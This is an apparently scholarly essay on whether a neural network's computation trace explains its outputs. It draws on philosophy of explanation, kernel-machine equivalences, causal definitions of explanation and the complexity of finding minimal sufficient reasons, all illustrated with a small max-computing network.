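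An explanation of a chess network's moves may not use the concepts that chess players use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to the quality of play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

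The philosopher Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. We designed the learning algorithm and the network's architecture but not the learned algorithm, so Guest and colleagues' claim that we know the mechanism because we designed it is true only of the first two. Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, "We are reverse engineering things we have made." Kästner and Crook recommend in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* borrowing strategies from the life sciences for this work, since biologists are used to studying organised systems that come without a plan.

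Gyges gives an example where the reverse engineering partly succeeded. Language models can often add two numbers correctly, although they are trained only to predict text. Researchers found that some models appear to represent numbers as positions on a circle or helix and to add them by rotation. When a user asks such a model how it got the sum, it describes carrying digits, the method taught in schools. Nobody would have learned about the rotations from the training objective, a list of matrix multiplications, or the model's incorrect description.

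Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" and "understanding" mean. *The New Associationism* (2026) notes that some writers use "mechanism" for everything inside a system that contributes to its behaviour, while others mean its units, activations and weighted connections. In the narrower sense, Guest and colleagues are right that we know the mechanism. Zakai accepts that their use of "understanding" is legitimate and maintains only that scientists also use the word in other valid ways.

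### Is the forward pass not an algorithm?

A defender of the trace could object that the forward pass is itself an algorithm, because it is a finite list of definite steps. On this view, we already have the level that Zakai says is missing.

Marr's levels do not rule this out. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls them a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because the boundary between one level and the next is usually a choice that has to be defended. Zakai also admits that the boundaries can be blurred and that each level has levels within it.

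Creel describes an algorithm as something abstract that different programs can carry out, in different programming languages and with different parts. In network A, the algorithm is to take x2 and add the amount, if any, by which x1 exceeds it. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the one out of it changes the trace but not the algorithm. A program that compares the two numbers and returns the larger one solves the same problem with a different algorithm. Each of the three levels in network A can therefore stay the same while the one below it changes, which is a reason to separate them regardless of what a reader finds illuminating.

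The trace of a network's operations is more specific than the algorithm the network implements, so someone can have the trace without having identified what it shares with the traces of other networks. This difference doesn't establish which of several abstract descriptions is right for a given network, and researchers need tests to show that the network really implements a proposed algorithm.

Someone can also know a program's algorithm and still be unable to explain a particular output. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and says that having one does not guarantee having another. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and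 the input data. A trace with every rounded value provides much of what run transparency requires. A researcher who knew the Qwen3 model's algorithm perfectly but had no such trace could not have explained why the model answered "New York City" in eight of its thousand replies about Richard Feynman.

### Three meanings of "why this output?"

So far, the dispute has been about how a trained network gets from an input to an output. People who ask why a network produced an output may instead want to know why these weights give this output, why training produced these weights, or why the output is correct.

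In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Anders Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data. He compares the two corresponding kinds of explanation to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

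Søgaard then asks which properties of networks make them opaque. He takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then rules), adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Non-linear functions do not make it opaque by themselves. The non-linear function ReLU, for example, works like a simple tax system in which nothing is due below a threshold and a fixed share is due on anything above it. Size does make a model opaque, because nobody can follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions.

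However, Søgaard's argument about size relies on the limits of human memory. People who consider the trace an explanation can agree that large networks are inference-opaque and still hold the indefeasibility thesis that complexity never stops an explanation from being one.

A model can be large without being training-opaque. In a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, each parameter is a frequency in the training data, such as how often the word "good" appears in positive reviews. Any parameter can be recalculated by counting, however many there are. A neural network's weights can't be recalculated this way, because each results from a long series of small adjustments, and each adjustment depended on all the weights at the time.

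The trace records none of these adjustments. To explain why the weight of x1 in h1 is 1, we would need the starting weights, the training examples, their order and the size of the steps. A complete record of training would include all of these, but someone could check every adjustment in it and still not see why training produced a network that outputs the larger number. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and that much work remains on how and why they form.

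Whether the output is correct depends on facts outside the network. Network A's output of 3 for (3, 1) is correct if the task is to find the larger number, but wrong if the task is to add the two numbers. The trace is the same for both tasks. Similarly, the mammogram system is right to call an image dense if the patient's breast tissue is dense, and we can't determine that from the system's weights.

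In science, the most important question is often why a prediction came true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a network may predict the result of an experiment without representing any theory of the entities involved. An account of the network may therefore not tell physicists why the experiment had that result.

Of the three questions, the trace can answer only why these weights give this output. The argument that the trace is a complete explanation was about that question, so this does not refute it. But an explanation can be complete for one question and still omit everything relevant to another.

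### The same output as a sum over training examples

A trained network's output can also be derived exactly using its training examples. Network A is small enough to work through as an example.

Suppose that, from the point in training where the weight of x1 in h1 was 0.8, only this weight changes. The training example (3, 1), with the desired output 3, raised it to 0.89. The next example is (2, 1), with the desired output 2. The network gives 1.78, which is 0.22 too low, so a step of the same kind raises the weight by 0.05 × 0.22 × 2 = 0.022, to 0.912. Training then stops, and a request comes in with the values (2.2, 1).

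The forward pass gives h1 = 0.912 × 2.2 − 1 = 1.0064, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0. The output is 2.0064, just enough for approval. We can also split the output by where it came from.

| Source | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Network before the two steps | 0.8 × 2.2 | 1.76 |
| Example (3, 1) | 0.05 × 0.6 × 3 × 2.2 | 0.198 |
| Example (2, 1) | 0.05 × 0.22 × 2 × 2.2 | 0.0484 |
| Output for (2.2, 1) | Sum | 2.0064 |

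Each example's contribution is the product of four numbers: the step size, the error on the example, the rate at which the output for the example rises with the weight, and the rate at which the output for the new request rises with the same weight. The product of the two rates measures how similar the example and the request are for this network, in the sense that changing the weight affects both outputs. Without the second example, the output would have been 1.958 and the system would have rejected the request.

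Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a general version of this. A kernel machine is a model that compares a new input x with stored examples x₁ to xₘ and adds up the results:

y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

The kernel K measures similarity, the coefficients a₁ to aₘ set how much each example counts, and b is a constant. Domingos showed that the output of a model trained by gradient descent has this form. To find the similarity of two inputs at a given moment in training, we multiply the rates at which their two outputs change with each weight, then add up these products over all the weights. K adds up this similarity over the whole of training. Each coefficient is an average of how strongly the error on that example pushed its output up or down, and b is the output of the untrained network.

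The theorem requires the output to be a differentiable function of the weights, meaning that it changes smoothly as they change, and the error to be a differentiable sum over the examples. It holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely small training steps, because the rates change as the weights change. In the example above, the rates stayed the same because only one weight moved and the output rose in proportion to it. Domingos considered the approximation generally good in practice, because step sizes have to be small anyway, but left open how far it holds for larger steps.

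Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that the steps used in practice are large enough to cause significant error, and derived a version that is exact for steps of any size. A real training step calculates the rates for the training examples once, then moves all the weights in a straight line to their new values. Their version therefore keeps those rates fixed during the step, but averages the rates for the new input along the line. This gives the step's exact effect on the output, and adding up all the steps gives the final output. The method also works when each step uses only a batch of the examples. For small image classifiers, they calculated the result to machine precision.

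They also criticise Domingos for calling his sum a kernel machine. The coefficients and the constant in his formula depend on the new input, as he acknowledges, whereas in a true kernel machine they are the same for every input. Bell and colleagues obtain a true kernel machine for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual error measure, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input. They ensure this by setting the last layer's weights to 0 before training. With other error measures, the sum may not reduce to a single kernel machine, but it is still exact.

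Domingos draws stronger conclusions from his result than the mathematics supports. He thinks it greatly reduces the problem of interpretability and casts doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. But the kernel depends on how the output responds to every weight at every stage of training, so any representations the network has formed affect the similarities. Computing a single term requires the weights from every training step and the rates of response for both inputs at each step, so someone who found the trace of a large model unhelpful would hardly be better off with this formula.

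Still, the sum entails the output just as the trace does, and it contains information that the trace does not. Suppose the two examples had come in the opposite order. The example (2, 1) would have raised the weight from 0.8 to 0.84, and (3, 1) would then have raised it to 0.912. The finished network and its trace for the request (2.2, 1) would be the same, but (2, 1) would contribute 0.088 to the output instead of 0.0484, and (3, 1) would contribute 0.1584 instead of 0.198. Because both training histories lead to the same trace, we could not determine from the trace alone which division is correct.

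## Which parts of the computation made the difference?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a case in which a true and complete account is a poor explanation. A board has two holes, a square one an inch wide and a round one an inch in diameter. A peg with a square cross-section, slightly less than an inch wide, fits through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could list the position and velocity of every particle in the board and the peg and deduce that the peg will not go through the round hole. But the usual explanation is that both objects are rigid and the peg is too wide from corner to corner. That explanation holds whether the board is steel or wood. Putnam thought the deduction from the particles was either no explanation or a terrible one.

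The list of particles is true, entails the outcome, and omits nothing, which are the same features used to argue for the trace. If the list is still a bad explanation, the likely reason is that it does not separate what mattered from what did not. This separation could be the property that critics of the trace have to name.

### Hexed salt and an input that cancels out

Philosophers used simpler examples of the same problem against the deductive-nomological model. In Henry Kyburg's example, a witch touches a sample of table salt with her wand, and the salt dissolves in water. All table salt hexed this way dissolves in water, because all table salt does. We can therefore deduce that the hexed sample dissolved, but the hex had nothing to do with it. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon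 concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Erasmus and colleagues replied that a network's complexity differs from the hex because the network uses its weights. But a computation can use a number that makes no difference to the result. In network A's trace for the request (3, 1), the input x2 = 1 enters the sums of all three hidden units. To see whether x2 affected the output, we can keep x1 at 3 and try every other value of x2.

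| Value of x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 3 − x2 | 0 | −x2 | 3 |
| From 0 to 3 | 3 − x2 | x2 | 0 | 3 |
| Above 3 | 0 | x2 | 0 | x2, which is more than 3 |

The system approves the request in every case. For values from 0 to 3, x2 adds to h2 whatever it takes away from h1, so the two effects cancel. The value of x2 was therefore irrelevant to the approval, like the hex in the salt example, even though the network used it three times. The value of x1 did matter, because if it had been below 2 and x2 had still been 1, the output would have been below 2 and the system would have rejected the request. The trace lists both inputs in the same way, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

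### Two tests for a difference-maker

Several philosophers have built this distinction into their definitions of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out James Woodward's interventionist account, in which an explanation needs a generalisation that links causes to the effect, and the actual values of those causes. The effect must follow from the two together, and the generalisation must also correctly predict how the effect would change if someone intervened on the causes. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor.

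Coulomb's law explains the strength of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The same law gives the field for a wire bent into a loop, so it answers what Woodward calls a "what-if-things-had-been-different" question. The colour of the wire does not belong in the explanation, because painting the wire would not change the field.

Network A's formulas do well on this account, since they give the decision for any pair of numbers. But an explanation of the approval of (3, 1) should leave out x2, because changing x2 alone would not have changed the decision. If the question is instead why the output was exactly 3, the explanation should include x2, because the output would have been 5 if x2 had been 5. The difference-makers thus depend on what is being explained, but once that is fixed, they can be calculated and don't depend on the reader's taste.

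An event has countless causal influences, and Michael Strevens includes in its explanation only those that pass a further test of relevance, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth*. To find these difference-makers, he starts with a true causal model of the event, a set of premises that entail that the event happened and follow the order of causes and effects. He then deletes every premise that the conclusion does not need and weakens the rest as far as possible while the conclusion still follows. When a rock shatters a window, its exact speed and shape influence the pattern of the cracks, but most such details are not needed to explain why the window shattered at all. Similarly, according to The Montreal Review's *Depth*, collisions between the molecules of a gas make no difference to whether the gas conforms to Boyle's law.

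For the request (3, 1), we would start with the nine weights, the two inputs and the threshold. We can delete x2 = 1. We can weaken x1 = 3 to the statement that x1 was at least 2. The exact weights matter only because they ensure that the output is never smaller than x1. This leaves three statements:

- The system approves a request if the output is at least 2.
- The output is never smaller than x1.
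- In this request, x1 was at least 2.

The approval still follows as a matter of logic. But we could weaken the third statement further, to say that at least one of the two numbers was 2 or more, provided that the second statement also covers x2. Strevens limits either-or premises like this by requiring what he calls cohesion, meaning that the situations a premise covers must be close neighbours from the standpoint of fundamental physics. "A rock or a sonic boom hit it" is therefore not an acceptable premise for explaining why a window broke, even though either can break one.

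It is hard to say whether a large x1 and a large x2 are close neighbours in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions more generally whether physics provides an objective basis for such judgements. The requirement also counts against explanations that scientists accept. Ecologists use the same equations for lions and zebras as for spiders and flies, though the two pairs have little in common physically. Strevens considers such explanations shallow unless they presuppose some account of the underlying mechanism, but Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use them do not see it that way. Deleting x2 requires no such judgement, so at least this part of the procedure is as objective as the argument for the trace needs it to be.

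### Is the trace only a worse explanation?

A defender can answer that the trace contains x1 = 3 and all the weights, so it contains everything that made the difference. On this view, the surplus detail makes the trace a worse explanation but still an explanation. Elliott Sober similarly holds that in biology one can always add low-level detail without detracting from an explanation, and that the worst one can say of the result is that it "explains too much".

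Erasmus and colleagues also set Woodward's account aside because he wants explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying" than those of the older models. They regard this as a pragmatic demand that has no bearing on whether something is an explanation. Although the phrase does sound like a matter of taste, the requirement to leave out x2 does not depend on anyone's satisfaction and can stand without the phrase.

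Another objection to Woodward would help the defender more. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake argue that a more detailed description always answers more what-if questions, so that on Woodward's account the lowest-level description always explains best. If they are right, the trace, weights included, explains better on his account than any summary of it, and only the rule about leaving out irrelevant factors counts against the trace.

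Philosophers who want a lot of detail accept this rule too. Carl Craver criticises Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's famous model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch" because it does not specify the molecular mechanisms that open and close the channels in the cell membrane. But he and like-minded mechanists ask for as much relevant detail as possible, so they still need a way to tell which details are relevant.

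Whether to call the trace a bad explanation or no explanation is partly a choice of words, and Putnam was willing to leave it open. More importantly, the trace contains the difference-makers without identifying them, just as a list of everyone who lives in a town contains the burglar's name without showing who broke in. A defender can reply that a trace is better than such a list, because anyone who has the weights can work out which inputs mattered. For network A, this took a table with three rows. For larger networks, the reply depends on how hard it is to work out which inputs mattered, which computer scientists have studied with precise definitions.

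### Halpern and Pearl's definition

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines explanation using a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. A context assigns values to the outside factors, and the equations then determine everything else. For network A, the context is the pair of numbers in the request. Halpern and Pearl represent a person's knowledge as the set of contexts the person considers possible.

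The definition builds on their definition of a cause. Roughly, a fact is a cause of an outcome if both are true and the outcome would have been false had the fact been different, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values. Holding other variables fixed matters in cases such as two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match is enough to burn it. The forest would have burned even without the first arsonist's match. But if we suppose the second arsonist dropped no match, the fire depends on the first match, so the first match counts as a cause.

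A set of facts then explains an outcome, for a given person who knows the causal model, if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: The outcome occurs in every context the person considers possible.
- EX2: In each of these contexts where the facts are true, they are a sufficient cause of the outcome. (Halpern and Pearl use this term for a cause that may include superfluous facts.)
- EX3: No smaller part of the set meets EX2.
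- EX4: The person considers it possible that the facts are true and also possible that they are not.

Suppose a clerk knows how network A works and that it approved a request, but has not seen the numbers. The possible contexts are all pairs in which at least one number is 2 or more. The fact that x1 was 3 meets all four conditions, so it explains the approval to the clerk. The fact that x2 was 1 fails EX2, because the approval must then be due to x1, and holding x1 fixed does not change that. The two facts together meet EX2 but fail EX3, because x1 = 3 is enough on its own. So even the complete input is not an explanation, and adding the intermediate values would not make it one.

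Halpern and Pearl let an explanation include a statement about the causal model, for people who do not know the model. Their example is Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, and someone who already knows that needs to hear about the job. The statement about the model must also be no more specific than necessary, so a list of all nine weights would fail if it is enough to say that the system approves a request when either number is at least 2.

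EX3 and its counterpart for models are thus objective requirements that the trace fails. More strangely, EX4 implies that nothing explains the approval to someone who has the trace. This person knows both the network and the input, so only the context (3, 1) is possible. Any fact about the request is then either certainly true or certainly false, and neither kind meets EX4. Halpern and Pearl accept such results. In another of their examples, heavy rain in April kept a forest from burning until June, and there were electrical storms in May and June. Nothing explains the June fire to someone who knows all this because, as they put it informally, this person already knows why it happened.

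This result means that someone who has the trace lacks nothing, which a defender of the trace might welcome, but it follows from how the definition represents knowledge. A person who has ruled out all contexts but one counts as knowing everything that is true in that context, including everything that follows from the weights. The definition cannot represent a reader who has checked the whole trace but has not noticed that x2 made no difference.

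Halpern later changed the definition. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies to neural networks a version in which the facts no longer have to be unknown. They must still be minimal, and they must help cause the outcome wherever both they and the outcome hold. They must now also guarantee the outcome in every context under consideration. Those contexts can now be all the inputs the system might receive, not just those that one person has failed to rule out. Under this version, x1 = 3 explains the approval even to someone who already knew that x1 = 3.

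### Minimal sufficient reasons

Researchers in formal XAI, which works with mathematically defined explanations, arrived at nearly the same idea from logic. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers. The journal could explain a rejection by telling the author that the paper had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system would have rejected any such paper whatever else was in it.

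A set S of values in an input x is a sufficient reason for a model's decision f(x) if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that shares those values. It is minimal if removing any value from S would make it insufficient. Minimal sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations or prime implicant explanations. A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. If a system approves anything that has property a, or properties b and c together, then a case with all three has the minimal reasons {a} and {b, c}.

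The counterpart is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of inputs whose values we could change, leaving the others as they are, to get a different decision. Three requests to network A show how the two kinds of explanation are related.

| Request | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal sets to change for a different decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Approved | x1 alone | x1 alone |
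| (3, 4) | Approved | x1 alone, or x2 alone | x1 and x2 together |
| (1, −2) | Rejected | x1 and x2 together | x1 alone, or x2 alone |

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, proved that the causal and logical definitions coincide if the contexts are all possible inputs and no input influences another. Two groups of researchers who started from different ideas thus agree on how inputs explain a decision. Their shared definition depends only on the model's decision for each input. A program that compares the two numbers and returns the larger one has the same sufficient reasons as network A, so we cannot learn from a sufficient reason how the network reached its decision.

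### What it costs to find one

To check that x1 = 3 is a sufficient reason, we had to consider every value of x2. A model with 60 free inputs that can each be 0 or 1 has more than a billion billion combinations, and a computer that tests a billion per second would need about 36 years to try them all. Some kinds of model can be checked without testing every combination.

A linear model makes its decision from a single weighted sum, and each input raises or lowers that sum independently of the others. We can therefore set each free input to its least favourable value and answer the question with one calculation. The same method works for any monotonic model, meaning one in which raising an input never lowers the output. Network A is monotonic, so if x2 can be anything from −10 to 10, we only need to test (3, −10), which gives 13 + 0 − 10 = 3. In most networks, however, an input can raise the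 output through one unit and lower it through another, and its net effect depends on the other inputs, so the least favourable combination is hard to find.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard such questions are for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no decision: decision diagrams, which include decision trees; perceptrons, which are linear models with a threshold; and neural networks with ReLU units.

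| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to approval? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

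An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists treat such algorithms as efficient. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case, and most researchers believe there is none. For co-NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a refutation. For example, a single counterexample shows that a set is not a sufficient reason, but confirming that it is one means ruling out every counterexample. Researchers think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and would probably remain hard for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. The #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and researchers believe they are even harder.

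Later papers extend this work to other models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies when one can efficiently explain ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) takes the same approach to models that add up separate functions of their inputs.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to explain. But Kelly and Chockler consider exact logic-based methods unsuitable for image classifiers, because such methods scale poorly and are efficient only for linear or monotonic models. Their own program, ReX, lacks the guarantee that exact methods provide. It ranks the pixels by their estimated influence, starts from a blank image, and restores pixels in that order until the network gives the original label again. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network, ReX took about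 six seconds per image to find all their types of explanation. Across three networks, the sets of pixels sufficient to restore the label averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4 per cent of the image.

One photograph shows why it matters whether a set of pixels guarantees a label. ResNet50 labels the photograph as a ladybug, and ReX finds a small set of pixels that produces this label when everything else is blank. Adding no more than 20 other pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The small set is therefore not a sufficient reason in the strict sense, which requires the label to stay the same whatever the other pixels are.

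### Interpretability as the ability to answer questions efficiently

Barceló and colleagues define one kind of model as more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first kind. Under the usual assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, decision trees are therefore more interpretable than neural networks for all four questions. This includes finding the smallest sufficient reasons, although no efficient method is known even for trees. The problem is NP-complete for trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks, and NP-complete problems are thought to be easier. Perceptrons are more interpretable than networks for every question except counting, which is equally hard for both.

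The definition can also distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 when the question is how few changes would reverse the decision. Their result requires a limit on the size of the weights and a further unproven assumption.

This bears on the claim that anyone who has the weights can work out what mattered. Running a forward pass is efficient for all three kinds of model, so the trace is easy to produce for each. Finding out which inputs made the difference is efficient for a perceptron but, as far as anyone knows, not for networks in general. Computers face this difficulty too, so it isn't due to the limited memory of human readers. The trace of a large network still entails its output, so the indefeasibility thesis still holds. But its defenders can no longer assume that someone who has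 the trace needs little extra work to find out which inputs made the difference.

The proposal has weaknesses as a definition of interpretability. It compares kinds of model, so it can't be used to judge a single network, even one as easy to analyse as network A. Under it, a perceptron with a million inputs is interpretable, although no one could take in all its weights. It also doesn't rank trees and perceptrons overall, since perceptrons do better on small sufficient reasons and trees do better on counting. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of questions and do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

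### Which reason, and compared with what?

Even with unlimited computing power, we would often find more than one minimal sufficient reason. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a network labels a photograph as a cat. The ears and nose might be enough for the label, but so might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. The number of reasons can also grow very quickly. Suppose a system approves an application if at least 10 of 20 boxes are ticked, and someone ticks all 20. Any 10 of the boxes are a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 reasons of equal size, even though the system is a simple perceptron.

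All of these reasons are correct, so the definition gives no basis for choosing one. Camburu likewise found that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of input features, whereas explanation methods seem to be designed as if there were only one. Someone who reports a single reason has made a choice, perhaps for the reader's convenience. Reporting all of them would avoid the choice, but 184,756 reasons are much harder to take in than the rule about 10 boxes.

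The result also depends on which inputs we consider possible. Suppose the two numbers in a request to network A always add up to 4, as they do in (3, 1). One of them must then be at least 2, so the system approves every possible request. The minimal sufficient reason is now the empty set, and neither number made a difference, although the weights, the input and the trace are unchanged. To identify the difference-makers, we therefore need to know which other requests were possible, and the trace does not contain that information.

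For image classifiers, the strict definition covers every possible arrangement of pixels, and almost all of these look like static. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies how much computation is needed for explanations that cover only inputs like those the model would receive in use. But someone has to decide which inputs those are. Chockler and Halpern discuss a network that detects brain tumours in scans, and they relax the definition so that a reason only has to make the result highly probable. Tumours are rare, so in scans from the general population almost any single pixel would pass as a reason for the answer "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern recommend considering scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, which is sensible but assumes a view of what the explanation is for.

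Finally, a sufficient reason can only be as informative as the inputs it contains. Someone whose paper was rejected learns something useful because they recognise page counts and font sizes and can change them. A list of 2,173 pixels has the same logical form but may mean nothing to a radiologist or a photographer. Kelly and Chockler do not claim that their explanations are easier to interpret than others, and they note that a network need not rely on cues that people understand. We could describe the cat by its ears and nose instead, but the network receives only pixels, so we would first have to decide which pixels make up an ear.

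## Must an explanation be shorter than what it explains?

Each request to network A has its own trace, and even a thousand traces would contain no general statement about what the network does. Many philosophers think that an explanation should account for many facts with a few principles. If they are right, the trace falls short in a way we can check by counting facts and principles, whether or not anyone feels enlightened by it.

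### Many conclusions from few patterns

The best-known theory of this kind is unificationism, which Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 and Philip Kitcher developed in the 1980s. Its model case is Newton's mechanics, in which a few laws account for the planets' orbits, a cannonball's path and the tides. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, which leaves fewer kinds of fact to accept without explanation.

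Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, describes an argument pattern as an argument in which letters replace some of the words, together with instructions for filling in the letters. One line of a pattern in genetics might be "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A must be the name of a gene variant. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns and has stricter instructions. Without strict instructions, a single pattern could cover almost everything. For example, "All A are B, x is A, so x is B" fits countless arguments because A and B can be any properties, whereas the letters in Newton's patterns stand only for quantities such as mass, position and velocity.

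Kitcher uses the term "explanatory store" for the set of patterns of derivation that best unifies the beliefs scientists currently accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a derivation is an acceptable explanation if it belongs to this store. For example, we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher argues that scientists already derive the sizes of things from their origin and later history, and that this pattern also covers objects without shadows. Deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern but no new conclusions. Kitcher treats the man who takes birth control pills similarly, because derivations with irrelevant premises unify less than derivations without them.

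The theory does less well when a derivation works in both directions. Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' earlier motions from their later ones as easily as the reverse, with the same kinds of premises. Most people would say that the earlier state explains the later one and not the other way around, but both derivations unify equally well.

### Is every weight a separate premise?

Erasmus and colleagues defend the indefeasibility thesis, which says that added complexity never stops an explanation from being one. Prasetya accepts the thesis for the four accounts of explanation they discuss, but argues that it is false under unificationism, which they don't discuss. A larger set of premises unifies less, so complexity counts directly against an explanation. How hard the explanation is to follow doesn't matter to a unificationist. Schrödinger's equation takes more mathematics than Newton's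 law of gravitation, but a unificationist compares only how much we can derive from each.

Prasetya applies this to the mammogram system. Its patterns are strict, because only numbers that represent pixels can replace the input letters. But its conclusions cover only the density of breast tissue, and its premises include every weight in the network. Prasetya considers it gerrymandering to join all the weights into one long sentence and count it as a single premise. So the system has no unifying explanation unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow.

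Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation outside the best-unifying set may give less understanding but is still an explanation, since Kitcher himself treats explanations as deductive arguments. They add that unificationism is a standard for judging whole theories, and that research on neural networks has some unity as a theory. For instance, researchers use gradient descent to train very different systems, and the ResNet-18 design behind the mammogram system can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

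The first part of this reply lowers Kitcher's standard, which requires a derivation to belong to the set that unifies best, not just to one that unifies a little. On the lower standard, the derivation of the flagpole's height from its shadow would be an explanation again, because a set of patterns that includes it still unifies to some degree. Only someone who already believes that every deduction of Hempel's kind is an explanation has a reason to accept that result.

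Prasetya's count of the premises is also open to doubt. Newton's mechanics needs a mass and a position for every planet, but in Kitcher's patterns these are values to fill in. We could treat weights the same way. "A unit outputs the ReLU of the sum of its inputs times its weights" is one line of a pattern and covers every unit of this type in every network. Kitcher wanted to reduce the number of *types* of fact we accept as ultimate, and 70 billion weights are arguably a single type. Counted this way, a few strict patterns yield the output of every such network on every input, and the trace is an instance of them.

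So Prasetya is right that the indefeasibility thesis does not hold on every account of explanation, but has not shown that networks fail Kitcher's test. The test's result depends on whether we count kinds of premise or individual numbers. Counting individual numbers fits the complaint about the trace better and is easy to try on network A.

### One proof for every request

Since h2 − h3 always equals x2 in network A, we can replace these two hidden units with x2 itself:

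y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2

There are then two cases.

- If x1 is at least as large as x2, the first term is x1 − x2, so y = x1.
- If x1 is smaller than x2, the first term is 0, so y = x2.

In both cases y is the larger input, and the proof holds for every pair of numbers. If each input could take 100 values, we would need 10,000 traces of 21 operations each to check this, and they would not cover values between the ones we tried.

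How much shorter the proof is than the trace depends on what we want to explain. If we only want to know why the system approved (3, 1), the proof is about as long as the five-line trace. The proof is far shorter if we want to know why the system approves every request in which at least one number is 2 or more.

A defender of the trace can also point out that its weights already compress a great deal. Nine weights determine the output for all 10,000 requests. Llama 3's 70 billion weights are tiny compared with a table of its responses to every possible text of 1,024 tokens, because the number of such texts has more than 5,000 digits. Only the intermediate values in the trace compress nothing. A critic who wants compression must therefore ask for something shorter than the weights, or for something that makes the facts we care about easier to derive.

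### The zip file

The most general form of the idea, in Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression*, is that understanding something means holding compressed information about it and being able to unpack it. On this account, a person who understands a subject better than someone else can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Wilkenfeld recalls a graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, the rest would have been no help, whereas a logician remembers the strategy and a few rules and can rebuild the proof from them.

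Wilkenfeld measures length with minimum description length, a tool from statistics. It adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 a million times takes only a few words to describe. Short descriptions also tend to predict better. A complicated curve that passes through every measurement also fits the measurement errors, so it will probably miss the next measurement.

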